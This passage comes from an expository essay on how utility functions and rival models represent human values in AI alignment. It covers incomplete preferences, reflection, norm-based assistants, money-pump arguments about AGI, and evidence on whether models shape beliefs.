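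Staying and moving might instead have exact values that the woman can't judge finely enough. Similarly, a traveller who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier probably still can't tell after putting a paperback in one of them, although each suitcase has an exact weight. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin disagreed with this view of values such as liberty and equality. As Spizzirri (2026) explains in *The Specification Trap*, he held that these values have no common measure, not just that people don't know what it is. The small-improvement argument can't show whether Berlin was right. Either way, a model of the woman's present judgements has to allow for gaps.

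A model that doesn't allow for gaps in a person's preferences will treat them as errors. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look imperfectly rational to a machine that learns from her choices, since she may choose at random and contradict herself. If the woman chooses to stay half the time, with or without the raise, a machine using the Boltzmann model will infer that both versions of staying are exactly as good as moving, so the raise must be worth nothing to her. Yet she would always choose staying with the raise over staying without it.

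Scoring each value separately avoids this mistake. Suppose staying scores 9 for freedom and 3 for security, staying with the raise scores 9 and 3.1, and moving scores 2 and 8. An option counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high on both values and higher on at least one. Staying with the raise is then better than staying without it, but neither is better or worse than moving.

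Spizzirri objects that such methods only postpone the problem. A machine that has to act must eventually select one option, so it will need hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision, and it can't ask a human about everything. This is a fair objection to the idea that separate scores remove the conflict. But the machine can use those scores to recognise when to ask, and few decisions are as hard as whether to emigrate.

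### Are values fixed and waiting to be found?

The offers that Ariely and co-authors collected were partly arbitrary, since they varied with people's social security numbers, but nearly everyone still offered more for the better of two wines. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, meaning that people form them while answering. Someone who forms an arbitrary price for one wine and then prices the other relative to it will look consistent, so consistency is weak evidence that she had a definite value in mind beforehand. People are probably harder to influence on matters they have thought about for years.

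London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model people who work out their values in more detail before they choose. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. They seem to have to either divide it or fight over it. After talking, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. If neither cares about the rest, each can have everything they want instead of half.

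The central theorem concerns one person who divides her best option into two more specific versions. It makes two main assumptions: her present valuation equals what she expects the option to be worth on average after reflection, and she thinks the two versions might differ in value. Suppose a holiday in Cardiff is worth 6 to her, and she expects to find that one version is worth 8 and the other 4, with equal weight on each. The average is still 6, but she can choose the version worth 8, so she expects to gain 2 by reflecting. In general,

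expected value of the better version > expected average of the versions = present value.

Reflection also takes time. If three rounds of it would add 2, 1 and 0.5 to her utility, and the time each round takes subtracts 0.8, she should stop after the second.

Reflection can sometimes resolve a conflict between values without an exchange rate. Suppose a friend asks the woman what she thinks of his novel, which she dislikes. Praising it scores 2 for honesty and 8 for kindness, while criticising it scores 9 and 3. She then realises that criticising it at his birthday party would score 9 for honesty and −2.5 for kindness, but criticising it in private, with suggestions, would score 9 and 8.5. The private conversation is the kindest option and no less honest than any other, so she doesn't have to decide how many points of kindness a point of honesty is worth.

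London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of producing such an option if the person's beliefs allow for one. The result depends mostly on that assumption, and the chance may be tiny. The woman deciding whether to emigrate could consider every town in the two countries and find none that offers both freedom and security.

This work is a reason not to treat someone's current utility function as final. But London and Mohseni describe an ideal agent who has already evaluated every possible refinement, and they give the real person a coarser version of that agent's view. Their model can therefore encourage the belief that the answers existed before the person found them. They also leave out experiences that change what a person cares about, and consider only more precise versions of existing commitments. The baker may always have wanted the rind and just overlooked a way to get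 it.

### What a single number leaves out

The utility of salt in a soup can peak at one pinch, and a single utility function can combine friendship, knowledge and fairness. The assumption that utility increases with the amount of each good comes from the theory of consumer choice, but people can easily read it into the phrase "maximise utility" and take it to mean "get as much as possible".

Reward functions encourage a different mistake, because designers usually add up the rewards from each step. Without discounting, a career with yearly rewards of 1, 2 and 3 has the same total as one with 3, 2 and 1, although many people would rather see things improve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that such functions do not easily represent promises. If the reward depends only on the present situation, helping a friend move house is worth the same whether or not you promised to do it, unless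 the designer includes the promise in the situation. A utility function over whole histories can represent both concerns, but without further limits it can fit any behaviour.

Treating values as nothing but preferences leaves out people's reasons. Suppose two women prefer the same comedy to the same war film, one because she wants to laugh and the other because she admires the comedy's photography. If we record only their preferences, we can't tell them apart and will probably recommend the wrong film to one of them next time.

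Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. The first woman might rate several films for humour and for beauty, then give humour more weight because she has had a hard day, and finally choose a film. If she can't weigh the two qualities against each other, the second stage leaves some films unranked.

A modeller could instead make humour and beauty inputs to a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this would be an improvement but not enough, because the function would still assume that a person can always weigh them against each other. Many values are also hard to reduce to simple features. For example, to judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to achieve and whether the action contributed to it. Choices alone may not contain enough information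 to learn such concepts, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using what language models have learned about the meanings of words.

### The wider critique and some replies

These objections are part of a broader critique of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the preferentist approach to AI. They associate it with four claims:

- People roughly maximise a utility function that represents their preferences.
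- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these norms. Such an assistant would not steer the woman towards either country while she had no preference between them.

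Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend models based on resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. On this view, many apparent mistakes are sensible shortcuts, such as habits that save people from planning everything. They suggest that this assumption may help separate preferences from mistakes where simplicity cannot. It excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational diner, but only because it assumes that people pursue their goals sensibly within their limits. This normative assumption is plausible, but the machine could not learn it from behaviour.

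In the discussion of *distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor worried that criticism of utility functions could go too far. The contributor imagined people becoming so afraid of extreme optimisers that they rejected everything that is technically a utility function, including cost-benefit analysis and rankings, and thought this would be a serious mistake.

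Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a list of every comparison a person might make would be enormous and offer little guidance in new situations. They also think people are usually willing to trade off their values against each other within a narrow task. A utility function may therefore be suitable for choosing a route to work, even if none is suitable for a whole life.

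Replacing preferences with norms doesn't remove the need for trade-offs either. Spizzirri argues that a principle such as "be helpful and harmless" leaves a conflict unresolved, because someone still has to decide which part takes priority in each case. The norms for a good assistant leave similar conflicts, since they might require it to be both honest and kind about a bad novel.

### What the utility picture gets right

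Thinking in terms of utility can reveal trade-offs that people would rather not see. Suppose a hospital spends £1 million on a treatment that costs £200,000 for each year of life it adds, while refusing to fund another that costs £10,000 a year. Moving the money to the second treatment would add 100 years of life instead of 5, so the managers face a trade-off even if they say that life has no price. We can see the problem without knowing the true value of a year of life, because the hospital is paying 20 times as much as it needs to for each one.

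A more ambitious defence is that people with any other kind of preferences are open to exploitation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a version of this argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems with cognitive abilities at least equal to those of humans. It has three premises:

1. If an agent breaks any of the four axioms of expected utility, a trader can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
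2. Artificial general intelligence will not be open to this kind of exploitation.
3. Knowing that a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three premises. The first two imply that such systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility, and the third is needed to make that conclusion useful.

The first premise fails for continuity. Someone who violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a risk of disaster, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01% or any smaller amount. This may seem unwise, but she gets a lower risk for her money, so her loss is not guaranteed.

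Complete preferences are more controversial. Suppose the woman starts with the option of staying with the raise. She has no preference between that and moving, so she might swap one for the other. She might then swap moving for staying without the raise, which is worse than what she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Bales nevertheless suspects that the exploitation argument works for complete preferences when the aim is to predict AI behaviour. Thornley's rule also means that after giving up the raise, she will refuse to swap moving for staying without it, so someone who sees only that refusal will think she prefers to move.

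Bales disputes the second premise by pointing out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one among the three people in the previous section. Boards have still survived in competitive markets, perhaps because few people exploit the cycles or because voting has other benefits. To exploit an agent's cycle, a trader has to know about it, want to profit from it and have the right goods to offer. Consistent preferences also offer limited protection, since a fraudster can cheat a perfectly consistent person by lying.

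Avoiding every possible cycle would also have drawbacks. Developers could spend the same effort making a system better at something else, such as understanding financial markets, and maximising expected utility exactly can require an impractical amount of computation. Removing even one cycle can conflict with the system's existing preferences. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the original system prefers C to A.

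The third premise fails and Tyler's recipe works for the same reason: every behaviour fits some utility function. A buyer who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple can be maximising utility if each item's utility changes over time. The conclusion is informative only if we already know something about which utility functions are plausible.

Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially where exploitation is likely. A similar pressure may affect people. But the money pump gives a traveller with cyclic preferences a reason to change one of them and does not determine which one. So even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that she had a consistent set of values all along.

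### Rival models mislead too

Models based on heuristics can make people's values look like accidents, even though people can follow simple rules for good reasons. According to the priority heuristic, someone may take a gamble because a difference between the options falls just below a threshold. She may still care about safety, even though she followed a simple rule. A father who always buys the car seat with the best crash rating ignores nearly everything else about it, but he follows this rule because he cares about his child.

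Resource rationality can mislead in the opposite direction, by making every mistake look rational. If a man pays for a gym he never visits, we can always suppose that cancelling isn't worth the attention it would take. Unless we can separately measure how much that attention is worth to him, this explanation is as hard to refute as a utility function that can depend on anything.

Other models divide a person into several agents, such as a far-sighted planner who wants to stop smoking and an impulsive doer who wants a cigarette. This is a convenient way to represent conflicting preferences, but it can lead us to believe that two decision-makers exist and that the planner is the real person. Belief in an inner rational agent is a similar mistake. The three stages that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose could also suggest that people consciously weigh their values before every choice, although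 they deny this and say that habit can take over one or more stages.

### Does learning a model change people's judgement?

If models influence what people believe about values, we might expect to find the models' assumptions in the work of researchers who use them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and scores them on questions about what values are.

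| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Neither defined nor described values | 79% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% |
| Treated values as static | 53% |

The last figure is the least reliable. The annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, and they were instructed to count a paper as treating values as static if it didn't explain how values change. The sample came from papers that cited four influential articles, mostly about learning from human preferences or feedback, so it was likely to contain many papers that rely on preferences. Even a paper that treats values as preferences may do so only for convenience. The survey is good evidence that these assumptions are common in this literature, but not that using the models caused anyone to believe them.

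Studies of economics students come closer to testing cause and effect. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that economics students betrayed their partners in a prisoner's dilemma about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students. They also asked students at the beginning and end of a term how honestly they would behave in situations such as finding a lost envelope of money. The honesty students predicted fell more often in a microeconomics class whose teacher emphasised self-interest than in an astronomy class.

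People who choose economics may already be more selfish, so later researchers tried to separate the effect of teaching from self-selection. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier studied donations by students at the University of Zurich and concluded that self-selection explained why economics students gave less. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose also found self-selection among economics students at the University of Washington, but they found that students of other subjects gave less after taking an introductory economics course. Economics students may also behave differently outside games than in them. When Anthony Yezer and co-authors left envelopes of cash in classrooms, economics students returned more of them than other students did.

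This evidence is mixed, and it bears only indirectly on what people believe about values. The studies measured selfishness, but utility functions don't imply selfishness, because a person's utility can depend on how well strangers are doing. Economics courses also teach much more than a model of preferences. At most, the results suggest that a course emphasising self-interest can change how some people answer questions or how much they give.

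A better test would randomly assign students to learn about either utility functions or a model that scores each value separately. The experimenter could then describe a woman whose priorities change from week to week. If the students who learned about utility functions were more likely to say she must have made a mistake, this would support Sotala's worry.
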